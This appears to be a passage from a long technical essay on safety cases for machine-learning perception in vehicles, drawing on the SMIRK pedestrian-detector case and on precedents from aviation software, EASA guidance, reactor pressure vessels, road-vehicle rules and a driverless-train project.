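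In the example, the detector must find the sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres, and report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of images. Paterson and colleagues don't give the figures that lead from the first decision to these percentages. At ten images a second, a 1% rate would allow up to 360 false stop signs an hour, so the requirement is safe only if the driving software discards nearly all of them.

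They then translate the requirements into a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which combines missed signs, false detections and box position. A detector can improve this score by drawing better boxes while missing more signs. The developers therefore have to show that a detector with the required score also meets the original requirements. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics as an open question.

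Experts can review the requirements, or developers can simulate a system that only just meets them to see how it behaves. For SMIRK, reviewers from several organisations inspected the requirements separately and then compared their findings. The team used the overlap to estimate how many problems they had missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's problems, so probably about half of all problems. That implies about 30 in total, of which the two have found 25. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all problems are equally easy to find, but engineers with similar training may all overlook the same problem.

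### Data and training

AMLAS requires data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The SMIRK team generated images from 4,928 simulated scenarios, using eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue that crossed or walked along the road at different speeds, angles and distances. Another 100 scenarios showed spheres, cubes and similar shapes that the system should ignore.

The team could reasonably call these data complete because they had defined the domain's population from the catalogue. A developer working with real streets has no such catalogue and must argue that the recorded people are varied enough. The simulated data also cover objects other than pedestrians poorly. Borg and colleagues point out that nothing appears in a simulated scene unless someone adds it, so the network never had to distinguish a person from a poster or a shop-window dummy.

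Even the right proportions are a matter of judgement, and the choice affects every average that the developers later report. Children and young people up to the age of 19 make up 23% of the Swedish population, 27% of pedestrians in accidents and 12% of those killed. The SMIRK team chose proportions close to those for deaths, with 12.5% children, and included somewhat more women than the statistics suggested, for fairness. Someone who wanted to prevent injuries as well as deaths could defend a much larger share of children.

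Developers may also have to fill gaps in their data. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany and contain too few scenes with heavy rain, so Paterson and colleagues remove signs that don't exist in Britain and add artificial rain. Developers can count the rainy images, but they have to judge whether artificial rain makes the task difficult in the same way as real rain.

During training, the developers keep a log of their decisions. The SMIRK team chose a confidence threshold of 0.448, at which false detections in the development data stayed within the limit of 0.1% per image. With a lower threshold, the system would have detected more pedestrians but also made more false detections. Measurements can show how many of each to expect at any threshold, but the developers still have to decide how many cases of ghost braking they would accept to avoid one missed pedestrian.

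### Verification

Engineers from another company, who hadn't helped to develop the network, tested it on separate images. This is good practice because developers who repeatedly see test results tend to adjust the network to the test. The results below are from this test.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images within 80 m with a correct detection | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
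| Images within 50 m with a missed pedestrian | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the monitor, the network produced too many false detections. The monitor fixed this but increased the share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres about eighteenfold. With the monitor, SMIRK no longer meets the last requirement as written. In their table of results, Borg and colleagues compare the 2.3% with a limit of 3% instead and count the requirement as met.

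Most of the additional misses were of a male road worker, one of only three human figures in the test images. The other two were a woman in business clothes and a boy. With the monitor switched on, missed images of the woman rose from 74 to 87, while those of the road worker rose from 54 to 2,600, almost 4% of his images. The development data included no road worker, so the monitor may have rejected him because his clothes were unlike those in that data. In operation, the monitor ignores an object once it has rejected it, so a single wrong rejection could prevent the car from braking for him.

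The test set contained more than 200,000 images, but they give little information about how SMIRK would respond to a fourth person. Publishing results in this much detail, which few commercial developers do, lets outsiders find problems like these.

AMLAS also encourages developers to include many difficult cases in the verification data. This is a good way to find faults, but developers who also need a failure rate must weight the cases, as in accelerated testing, or collect a second, representative test set.

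Mathematical proofs can supplement tests. For a given set of images, developers can sometimes prove that fog below a certain density will not change the network's classification. The proof covers only those images and the developers' model of fog, and current methods can't handle many of the large networks used in industry.

### Deployment

The last stage checks the network inside the complete system, and Paterson and colleagues require developers to repeat the tests on the vehicle's own computer.

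The SMIRK team tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, occurred at least once. In all 25, the car began to brake as soon as the radar reported an imminent collision, but it still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian was 20 metres away and running towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, and the brakes had hardly any effect before the collision. In the other, braking reduced the speed from 40 to 11 km/h.

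Both scenarios ended in collisions but counted as passed because the requirement was to start braking. Perhaps no system could have avoided these collisions, but someone has to decide whether a braking system that can't prevent them is acceptable on this road. SMIRK also passed 25 variants with slightly different speeds and distances, and never braked for any of the simple shapes. Even if all 50 pedestrian scenarios had been sampled at random, passing them would show with 95% confidence only that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 6% of scenarios.

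After deployment, developers have to watch for changes in the system and its surroundings. Paterson and colleagues report that clinical use of an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed a hazard the developers hadn't anticipated. The system could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the developers had to reconsider their original hazard analysis. Monitoring can catch such problems only if someone is looking for them, and developers need to decide in advance which findings would make them withdraw the system.

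### Connecting perception errors to accidents

The requirements for SMIRK treat all missed pedestrians within 50 metres alike. Salay and colleagues argue that developers should instead identify the errors that can cause a crash, and provide a template for doing so, which they call a linking argument.

Its basic unit is a "hazardous misperception pattern", which combines a driving situation with the sequences of errors that would be dangerous in it. For example, if a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic and its detector misses an approaching vehicle for long enough, the car will start to turn and the two will collide. The same misses would do no harm if the car were parked. Developers use analysis and experiments to find out how many misses in a row are dangerous, and at what distance.

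In simplified form, the argument calculates the rate of crashes caused by perception errors as

*R* = Σ *s*<sub>*i*</sub> × *m*<sub>*i*</sub> × *c*<sub>*i*</sub>

For each pattern *i*, *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is how many times per hour the situation occurs, *m*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors in that situation, and *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that a crash follows. Developers then break *m*<sub>*i*</sub> down by conditions that affect only perception, such as lighting.

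Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car once every ten hours, and a dangerous sequence of misses leads to a crash half the time. These figures are invented, as are the others.

| Light | Share of encounters | Probability of a dangerous sequence | Contribution to *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 95% | 10⁻⁶ | 0.95 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Low sun | 5% | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The crash rate for this pattern is 0.1 × 5.95 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.5, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Encounters in low sun account for 84% of this rate, although they make up only one in twenty encounters. Halving the probability of a dangerous sequence in good light would reduce the crash rate by 8%, while halving it in low sun would reduce it by 42%.

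An average over all images can't show this, because it gives most weight to the most common conditions and treats harmless errors like dangerous ones. In SMIRK's results, for example, the network without the monitor missed a pedestrian within 50 metres in 165 images, or 0.18% of such images. It also missed 165 pedestrians who were partly outside the picture, or 16% of that group, and these are probably the same cases. Some of these people may already have crossed safely, but others may be about to step in front of the car, which is when an emergency brake should work.

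Averages can also make a detector look worse than it is. With the monitor on, most of SMIRK's remaining false detections were of distant children, whose boxes overlapped too little with the correct ones. The score counts these as errors, even though braking for the child would have been right.

The linking argument lets developers who replace the detector but not the driving software keep the analysis of dangerous situations and repeat only the measurements of the detector's errors. But if they change the driving software, a sequence of misses that used to be harmless may become dangerous.

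The calculation also depends on a claim that the listed patterns cover all hazardous errors. This may be easy to defend on an empty country road, but in a city it again raises the problem of situations that nobody has thought of. A precise-looking crash rate could easily obscure both this claim and the assumption that the rest of the system works as designed, so a reviewer should examine them before checking the arithmetic.

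### Two criteria for "acceptably safe"

A safety case has to define "acceptably safe". Developers can use a quantitative target and ALARP (risk as low as reasonably practicable) together, but the two lead to different arguments.

With a quantitative target, the argument is mainly statistical, and how carefully the developers built the detector doesn't enter into the calculation.

An ALARP argument follows the development process. For data collection, training, testing and operation, the developers list the available safety measures and explain why they took some and rejected others. They also need a rule for when to stop. For example, they might stop collecting night images once another 10,000 no longer noticeably reduce the number of misses. A test set full of difficult cases shows where another measure would help.

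ALARP still involves numbers. Suppose a second camera costs €200 per car, or €2 million for a fleet of 10,000. The developer should clearly install it if it would prevent five deaths, but few people would insist on it if it would prevent a thousandth of a death. To tell which is closer to the truth, the developer needs an estimate of how many deaths the present system will cause. If that estimate is uncertain by a factor of a thousand, so is the benefit of the camera. Developers often rely instead on what the industry considers good practice, but little is established for learned perception.

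A pedestrian detector should meet its target and also keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A detector that satisfies only ALARP could still be too dangerous for the street, and one that only meets its target may lack a cheap radar that would make it much safer.

### Arguing from the causes of errors

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, also starts from a quantitative criterion:

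*P*(*G* | *A*) ≥ *AC*

Here *A* stands for the assumptions about operating conditions and *G* for what the system guarantees, such as detecting pedestrians above a certain size. *AC* is the lowest acceptable probability that the system meets this guarantee when the assumptions hold. Because a measured failure rate is only an approximation in city traffic, Burton combines it with evidence about why failures happen.

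SMIRK's road worker can illustrate the chain of causes. The development data contain no road workers, which leaves the monitor with a weakness. An image of a road worker then triggers an error, and if no later stage corrects it, the car doesn't brake. Developers can intervene at several points and need different evidence for each:

- They can add images of road workers and show that the weakness disappears.
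- They can look for similar weaknesses with targeted tests, for example with people in other unusual clothes.
- They can change the later stages, so that one rejection no longer rules out braking, and measure how many errors still get through.

Developers can use this kind of argument to explain why a low failure rate in tests should continue in service, which the rate alone can't show. It also helps them notice when a safety measure against one hazard makes another worse, as SMIRK's monitor did. But it covers only the causes of failure someone has identified. Burton expects that developers of many applications won't be able to make a convincing argument without restricting what the system does or where it operates.

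### A driving model without a separate detector

All of these arguments depend on the detector having an output that engineers can compare with the truth. Some newer driving systems have no such detector. SimLingo, for example, is a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and plain-language instructions and produces driving actions and a written commentary.

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built part of a safety case for SimLingo in a driving simulator. They identified five functions, including processing camera images properly and rejecting dangerous instructions, and examined what could go wrong in nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking or reversing. From this they developed two reusable argument patterns, one for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions in each situation and the other for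 arguing that it accepts safe ones. Under their method, developers look for evidence in the system's documentation and outputs.

The patterns address a real hazard, since a passenger might tell the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it. But a system that fails to detect that person will not reject the instruction. The safety case includes a claim that SimLingo processes camera information properly, but the two patterns don't develop this claim. Yu and colleagues leave patterns for inconsistent perception and uncertainty to future work.

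It isn't clear how the steps used for SMIRK could support that claim. If the model doesn't output boxes, engineers can't measure how many pedestrians it misses or how inaccurately it locates them. The linking argument also lacks the perception errors it starts from, because a wrong turn may come from a missed vehicle or from a bad decision about a vehicle that the model registered. The commentary might help, but a sentence such as "I am slowing down for a pedestrian" doesn't prove that the pedestrian caused the braking. Developers can still test the driving as a whole, but that requires far more evidence for rare accidents.

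They could also run a separate pedestrian detector alongside the model, let the detector apply the brakes, and build a conventional safety case for it. That case would cover only the hazards that braking can prevent. Updates are another difficulty. Lee and colleagues note that many applications depend on models from other companies, which may change them without notice, so the evidence may describe a version no longer in use.

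### The pedestrian case without its numbers

Removing every number from the SMIRK case shows how much of it depends on them.

| Step | What remains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Missed pedestrians and ghost braking | Little, since the ratings are mostly verbal |
| Operational domain | A country road in clear daylight | The speed limit and the number of pedestrians |
| Requirement | "Detect pedestrians in time to brake" | The distance and the permitted share of misses |
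| Data | The kinds of people, poses and movements | How many examples of each are enough |
| Training | The log of decisions and reasons | The confidence threshold |
| Verification | A description of the errors found | Any way to decide whether the detector passed |
| Deployment | The plan for tests and monitoring | The result that would stop the service |

Without a numerical failure-rate target, the hazard analysis would stay almost the same, and most of the reasons for the design would still hold. The requirement and the verification need a target, because every learned detector makes some errors and the developers must say how many are too many. SMIRK also can't run without a confidence threshold and a time to collision at which to brake, and a safety case has to justify those values.

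SMIRK's safety case limits the detector's errors per image. It doesn't give a rate of dangerous failures per hour or calculate how many pedestrians the car would hit. It therefore comes close to the kind of substitution in which the developer states no rate, but doesn't qualify because it still uses error rates. A case with no rates would have to leave out the test that decides whether the detector is good enough, which developers of learned perception will rarely be able to do.

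## Where regulators and engineers already accept an argument

Regulators already approve some safety-critical systems, such as aircraft software and reactor pressure vessels, without a measured rate of dangerous failures. Developers of learned perception can cite these as precedents. How much a precedent helps depends on what its applicants claim in place of a measured rate, what supports that claim, and whether learned perception has the same support.

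### Conventional aviation software

Aviation software has a development assurance level, from A to E, instead of a failure-rate target. DO-178C, the standard for such software, sets 71 objectives for level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E. A developer who meets the objectives claims to have looked for errors with rigor that matches the severity of a failure's consequences. DO-178C warns against reading a level as a failure rate, so level A doesn't mean that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

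The support comes mainly from complete requirements and from code that developers can trace to them. Developers test every requirement and must remove or justify any code that doesn't trace to one. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. Suppose a program sounds an alarm if the sensor works and either the height is too low or the speed is too high. Four well-chosen tests out of the eight possible combinations can show this for all three conditions.

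This process can't correct a bad requirement. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The software met its requirements, but those requirements let it act on a single sensor, and the engineers had assumed that pilots would quickly counteract it. Accidents of this kind have been rare in decades of airline service, which is a good reason to trust the process for software whose requirements people can write down and check.

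Learned perception lacks most of this support, since engineers can't trace a network's parameters to requirements and learn little from running all of its code. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) points out that reviewers also can't read the parameters to check whether they are accurate and consistent, although tests on data can meet some of the objectives of such reviews.

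*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives another reason, that aviation's method assumes deterministic software and neural networks aren't deterministic. This claim is too strong, because a trained network with fixed parameters normally gives the same output for the same image. The difficulty is that nobody can predict that output from the requirements.

Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing the operational domain into many very small domains, each with its own required behaviour, training data and tests. Engineers could then trace a requirement such as "detect a person beside the track in fog" to a particular set of images and, with methods for explaining networks, perhaps to the parts of the network that respond to those images. This would narrow the gap, but someone would still have to list the small domains. Thomas and Conrad expect such measures to bring the network itself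 only to the lower safety integrity levels. For most safety-critical uses, other parts of the system would have to compensate for its errors.

### What EASA asks for in place of traceability

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work with them. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA also released a draft third issue of its AI concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments open until 12 August. According to its announcement (EASA, 2026), the draft extends the paper to advanced automation, where a human may be absent during the operation.

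The second issue, from March 2024, gives the most detailed account of how a learned component should fit into a safety assessment. The main substitute for traceability is learning assurance, the controlled process for data, training and testing. Developers must also define the operational domain and show that their data and tests cover it. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA suggests dividing the domain into multidimensional boxes and checking how much data each box contains and how stable the model is there. The twelve factors in the earlier street example would produce about 244 million boxes, most of which would stay empty.

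The concept paper doesn't set a fixed failure rate for the learned part. However, if the system needs a quantitative safety assessment, EASA expects developers to use performance measurements to estimate conservatively how likely each failure of that part is. It suggests starting with the ways the model can fail and a measured error for each. Developers then add a margin for new data, work out how later processing changes the probability, and look for conditions in which the model does especially badly.

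Suppose a traffic detector misses 2% of aircraft in tests, and the assessment adds a margin of one percentage point for new data, giving 3%. If the tracking software recovers half of the missed aircraft, the system still misses 1.5%. With one aircraft on a collision course every 100 flight hours, the system would miss such an aircraft 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, fifteen times the usual target for a major failure on a large aeroplane. These invented figures show that the requirement can be hard to meet.

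EASA therefore asks more of a learned component than of conventional software, which never needs its own failure probability. The developer has to follow a rigorous process and may also have to estimate how often the component fails. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs further investigation.

For now, EASA avoids the hardest cases by excluding learned components at levels A and B, and it doesn't let developers assign a lower level to part of a learned component. On large aeroplanes, hazardous failures usually call for level B, so the exclusion mostly keeps learned components out of functions whose failure probability engineers must calculate. In lighter aircraft, level C can be enough for a hazardous failure, so a learned component may still need an estimate. EASA won't initially accept a learned traffic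 detector for an aircraft without a pilot, because its failures would be catastrophic.

EASA's public descriptions of the newer documents support the same conclusion. In *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale article on the proposed rules, EASA says the rules initially limit how critical an AI system may be, forbid learning during operation, and require measurable performance indicators and monitoring in service. In a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) asks how the evidence for a system is linked to its safety assessment, and insists that introducing AI can't lower safety expectations. Neither description mentions a fixed failure rate for the learned part.

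*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post, reports that the June draft treats the operational domain as a "proxy" for traceability, so developers show that an output occurred within the declared conditions instead of showing which requirement it came from. For perception, this would be a weak substitute, because a detector can miss a pedestrian in conditions well within its domain. The post also describes a possible reduction of one assurance level for systems that clearly make flying safer overall, unless their failure would be catastrophic. If the final text keeps this idea, it could help a pilot's aid that prevents more collisions than it causes.

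Engineers also lack a finished industry standard. Thomas and Conrad report that ED-324, the standard for aviation products containing AI, was due at the end of 2024. On 2 October 2026 it was still a draft with a target date of 31 December, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). Researchers have nevertheless reconciled some learned components, including a classifier for runway signs, with the existing standards up to level C.

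### Learned software with a complete specification

A network can meet the traditional standard if engineers know the correct output for every input. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, demonstrated this with two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. Each system receives measurements such as the distance and direction of another aircraft and chooses a manoeuvre. Existing tables list the correct choice for each combination, but the tables for a full system are too large for current aircraft computers.

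The researchers trained networks to reproduce the tables in less memory. They then ran the networks on every entry and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. In operation, the system uses the stored answer if there is one and the network's answer otherwise.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
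| Corrections stored | About 7,500 | About 814,000 |
| Size of the complete system | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

The combined system agrees with its table on every entry, so its developers need no estimate of how well the networks generalise. They trained and tested the networks on the same data, which would be a serious mistake in perception but is reasonable when the data contain every case. The guarantee does not directly cover values between the listed combinations of measurements, and it depends on the table being right. Real collision-avoidance systems have many more combinations, roughly a billion for each network in the version for unmanned aircraft.

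This method can't work for a camera. The number of possible images at 4,290 by 2,800 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has about 87 million digits. Unlimited memory wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody has a table that gives the correct output for every image. Christensen and colleagues could check their networks completely because other equipment had already done the perception. Their system assumes every aircraft reports its position by radio.

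### Reactor pressure vessels in Britain

The core of a pressurised-water reactor sits inside a thick steel vessel. If the vessel burst, the emergency cooling systems might not keep the core covered with water, and no practical second barrier would reliably prevent a large release of radioactive material. British operators therefore argue that a sudden, complete failure of the vessel is so unlikely that the safety case can discount it. They call this "incredibility of failure", and engineers usually associate it with a rate of about 10⁻⁷ per year or less. The Office for Nuclear Regulation accepts such claims, but its assessment principles describe discounting failure as an onerous way to make a safety case.

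Service records alone can't support a rate this low, so the claim has to rest far more on the argument than on the records. Light-water reactors have run for well over 10,000 reactor-years without a burst vessel. By the 3/λ rule, 10,000 reactor-years show only that the rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴ per year, which is 3,000 times the claimed rate.

*The demonstration of incredibility of failure in structural integrity safety cases* (Bullough, Burdekin and colleagues, 2001) divides this argument into four parts, or "legs". The first is good design and manufacture, including proven steel and careful welding. The second is functional testing, in which operators fill the vessel with water and raise the pressure above the normal working level. The third is an analysis of how the vessel could fail. The fourth is forewarning, such as inspections that find a crack before it becomes dangerous. The legs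 rely on different kinds of evidence, so a mistake in one need not invalidate the others.

The third leg shows how much the argument owes to physics. In its simplest form, fracture mechanics gives the critical size of a crack as

*a* = (1/π) × (*K*/(*Y*σ))²

Here *K* is the toughness of the steel, σ is the stress and *Y* depends on the shape of the crack. With a toughness of 100 MPa√m, a stress of 300 MPa and *Y* = 1.12, the critical size is about 28 mm. British practice is to aim for a safety factor of two on crack size. If a crack could grow by 2 mm over the life of the plant, inspectors would have to show that they can reliably find cracks of 12 mm, because such a crack would grow to 14 mm, half the critical size. These figures are illustrative, and real analyses are much more detailed.

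Engineers also had to test the inspections. In an international trial that began in the 1970s, teams used ultrasound to search thick steel plates for flaws. The procedure that was standard then performed poorly even on some large flaws. Better procedures followed, and for Sizewell B, Britain's only operating pressurised-water reactor, an independent centre checked the inspection methods on test pieces with known flaws. The argument that failure is incredible therefore includes measured detection rates, much as an argument about a pedestrian detector would.

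Engineers can miss defects even in well-understood materials. In 2012, inspectors at the Belgian reactor Doel 3 found thousands of small flaws in the vessel's steel. Hydrogen had caused them during manufacture in the 1970s, but no one recognised the problem at the time. The first leg of the argument had partly failed, but engineers could measure the flaws, test similar steel and calculate whether the vessel would hold. The regulator allowed the reactor to restart in 2015.

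Developers of learned perception can copy the arrangement by building the network carefully, testing it under unusually difficult conditions, analysing how it fails, and monitoring it for early signs of trouble. The analysis would be the weakest part, because they have no equation for the largest image change a network can tolerate. A crack grows gradually, which gives inspectors time to find it, but a network may work for years and then miss a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume without any earlier sign.

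### Road vehicles: indicative rates and careful drivers

Road rules differ in how much they rely on a number.

| Rule or standard | Failure or accident rate | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Indicative: 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | No unreasonable risk compared with similar transport |
| UN regulation adopted in June 2026 | No single figure in the draft approved in January | A safety case, with a competent and careful driver as the benchmark |
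| British Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | None | Acceptably safe driving, judged by principles based on careful and competent drivers |
| ISO 21448 | None fixed by the standard | That the vehicle meets acceptance criteria the manufacturer has justified |

The European regulation on approving fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to define acceptance criteria from accident data, the performance of careful drivers and the state of the art, where these are available. The figure of 10⁻⁷ appears only in a footnote, as one that manufacturers could consider when they introduce a vehicle. They may use other measures if they show that these also lead to an absence of unreasonable risk.

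The European figure is still demanding. The American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles corresponds to about 2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour at 20 miles an hour, twice the European figure. The European figure also covers the whole vehicle and every kind of fatal accident it might cause, whereas aviation sets a target for each failure separately. If a manufacturer allowed perception errors to cause a fifth of the permitted deaths, perception would have a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Since nobody can test for thirty million hours before the first vehicle goes on sale, the manufacturer needs an argument even if it adopts the European figure.

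The UN regulation makes the safety argument central. It follows UN guidelines that combine an audit of the manufacturer with simulation, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring in service. Each method can reveal faults that the others miss.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to improve road safety overall. The Act does not specify an accident rate. The government announced plans in 2025 to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

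The phrase resembles an older test in British criminal law, under which driving is careless if it falls below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. Courts apply this test after an event, to one driver in one situation, and witnesses can describe what that driver should have seen. A regulator approving an automated vehicle has to judge situations that haven't happened yet.

Engineers can sometimes turn the careful driver into an exact model. An earlier UN regulation, on automated lane-keeping, models how such a driver responds when another car cuts in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres before the brakes begin to act. The automated car should avoid any collision that this driver could have avoided.

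This gives engineers a clear test without a failure rate. But the model assumes that the driver sees the other car, and calculates only what happens next. A corresponding model for the man in the bear costume would have to include a rule for when a careful driver recognises him as a person. People can judge this in a particular photograph, but they can't give a formula that works for all of them.

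ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example when a camera system works as designed but can't recognise a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard asks manufacturers to show that the remaining risk is acceptable both in known dangerous situations and in unknown ones. Manufacturers choose and justify their own acceptance criteria, which may require the vehicle to be at least as safe as an existing system, to reduce the overall number of accidents, or to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

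From an acceptance criterion, manufacturers can derive a validation target, such as a number of hours to drive without a certain error. The standard describes a calculation of this form:

*R* = *A*/(*P*<sub>*E*</sub> × *P*<sub>*C*</sub> × *P*<sub>*S*</sub>)

*A* is the acceptable rate of harm, and *R* is the permitted rate of the error that could cause it. The other terms are the probabilities that the error happens in a dangerous situation, that nobody then prevents the accident, and that the accident causes harm of the stated severity. The table uses invented figures and an acceptable rate of 10⁻⁸ serious injuries per hour.

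| Error | *P*<sub>*E*</sub> | *P*<sub>*C*</sub> | *P*<sub>*S*</sub> | Permitted rate per hour | Error-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car brakes for no reason | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 150,000 |
| The car fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 75 million |

Unnecessary braking is usually harmless because there may be no car close behind, or its driver may react in time. Manufacturers can demonstrate a rate for this error through testing, since a test fleet could gather 150,000 hours in a few months. When a driverless car fails to brake for a pedestrian, few protections remain, so taking them into account hardly reduces the testing needed. Manufacturers therefore need other evidence for this more serious error.

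None of these rules settles whether such other evidence exists for learned perception. They are recent, and they mostly leave the manufacturer to explain why its evidence is sufficient and the authority to decide whether it is. They are good precedents for the legal form of a safety case but weaker ones for its content.

### Obstacle detection on a driverless regional train

The German project safe.trAIn tried to build a safety case for a task close to street perception. A driverless regional train needs to detect people and objects on the track, and its route isn't sealed off like a driverless metro's. But the train can't leave its rails, and its route changes little from day to day. The task therefore falls between aircraft detection and city driving.

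European railway law gives developers three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. They can follow an accepted code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. Thomas and Conrad find that the first two offer limited help. No generally accepted rules exist for safety-critical machine learning, and driverless metros are of limited use as a comparison because they run in a protected environment.

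A perception system could also be compared with a human train driver, but the standard this sets depends heavily on how one measures the driver's performance. Thomas and Conrad mention a simple assumption of one human error per 1,000 hours, which would be a fairly demanding standard. They also cite research suggesting that drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. A train travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs almost 400 metres to stop, so a driver often sees the obstacle too late. A system that matched the driver by this second measure could fail to prevent 70% of collisions.

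For an explicit estimate, engineers first work out how often people or objects will be on the track. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how safety requirements can then specify the percentage of these people and objects that the system must detect. According to Thomas and Conrad, the safe.trAIn project considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate, which means the system may miss at most one in a hundred obstacles that require a response.

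About 300 independent encounters without a miss would support a 1% miss rate with 95% confidence, so a test programme could realistically demonstrate it. Railway standards, however, express safety integrity levels (SILs) as rates per hour. An earlier analysis that Thomas and Conrad cite put the objectives for selected automated driving functions at SIL 1 or higher, up to SIL 3 in exceptional cases. Whether a 1% miss rate meets such a level depends on how often dangerous obstacles appear.

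| Safety integrity level | Highest permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour | A 1% miss rate is enough if a dangerous obstacle appears at most once in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 hours |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 100,000 hours |

On a fenced line with few level crossings, dangerous obstacles may be rare enough for SIL 1. If an obstacle appeared every 100 hours, the same detector would miss one every 10,000 hours and fall short of SIL 1 by a factor of ten. Fences and warning systems at crossings can therefore contribute as much to the argument as a better detector. The 300 encounters must resemble real ones and include cases such as people lying between the rails in the rain.

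*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes the project's argument, which starts from a list of 22 known problems with AI that could affect safety, such as inaccurate labels, poor robustness and changes in the data after deployment. The project aims to show that developers have dealt sufficiently with each one.

For each problem, the team works out what it means for the train. Poor robustness, for example, might mean that the detector misses people in fog or heavy rain. The team then sets a requirement it can check, such as a minimum detection rate in heavy rain, and assigns a test or other measure to a stage of development. Many of the tests can run automatically whenever the model changes, with their results added directly to the safety case. An independent assessor has to approve the case before the train enters service.

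The thresholds remain a weak point. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that it may be unclear how a particular problem affects the safety of the whole train, so a team of railway, safety and AI experts has to judge what is good enough. A detector could pass every threshold without anyone knowing whether it misses fewer than 1% of obstacles. The paper reports no measured failure probability for the detector.

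For 17 of the 22 problems, Zeller and Schnitzer name tests, reviews or other ways to deal with them. They couldn't show that they had dealt sufficiently with four:

- They found no adequate way to show that synthetic images are close enough to real ones.
- They lacked methods to identify all the rare, difficult cases in the operational domain and to detect unfamiliar situations reliably during operation.
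- The project didn't address how to deal with the different kinds of uncertainty in the model's results.
- Methods to detect changes in the data during operation exist, but the project hadn't applied them to the train.

They considered the remaining problem, a change in what counts as an obstacle, irrelevant because people won't evolve during the lifetime of a train. This is reasonable for human bodies, but the objects people take onto level crossings do change, as they did with the arrival of electric scooters.

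The four unresolved problems matter more than their number suggests. Developers use synthetic images largely because real examples of people on the track are scarce, and monitors for unfamiliar situations are meant to cover whatever the data leave out. The project therefore made the most progress on problems that good engineering practice can handle, and the least on those that make a failure rate hard to establish. Zeller and Schnitzer point out that the list of problems may also be incomplete. They raise a similar doubt about the SMIRK case, where the argument was huge even for a very restricted domain and might still have gaps.

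### What the precedents rely on

The cases in which regulators have long accepted an argument have strong support from outside the argument itself.

| System | Claim in place of a demonstrated rate | Main support | The same support for street perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional aviation software | Rigorous development has removed dangerous errors | Complete requirements, traceable code, decades of service | Partial: the process carries over, the complete requirements don't |
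| Reactor pressure vessel | Sudden failure is too unlikely to consider | Fracture mechanics, tested inspections, decades of service | Mostly missing: no comparable theory predicts when a network fails |
| Networks that compress a table | Every listed output is correct | A complete table to check against | Missing |

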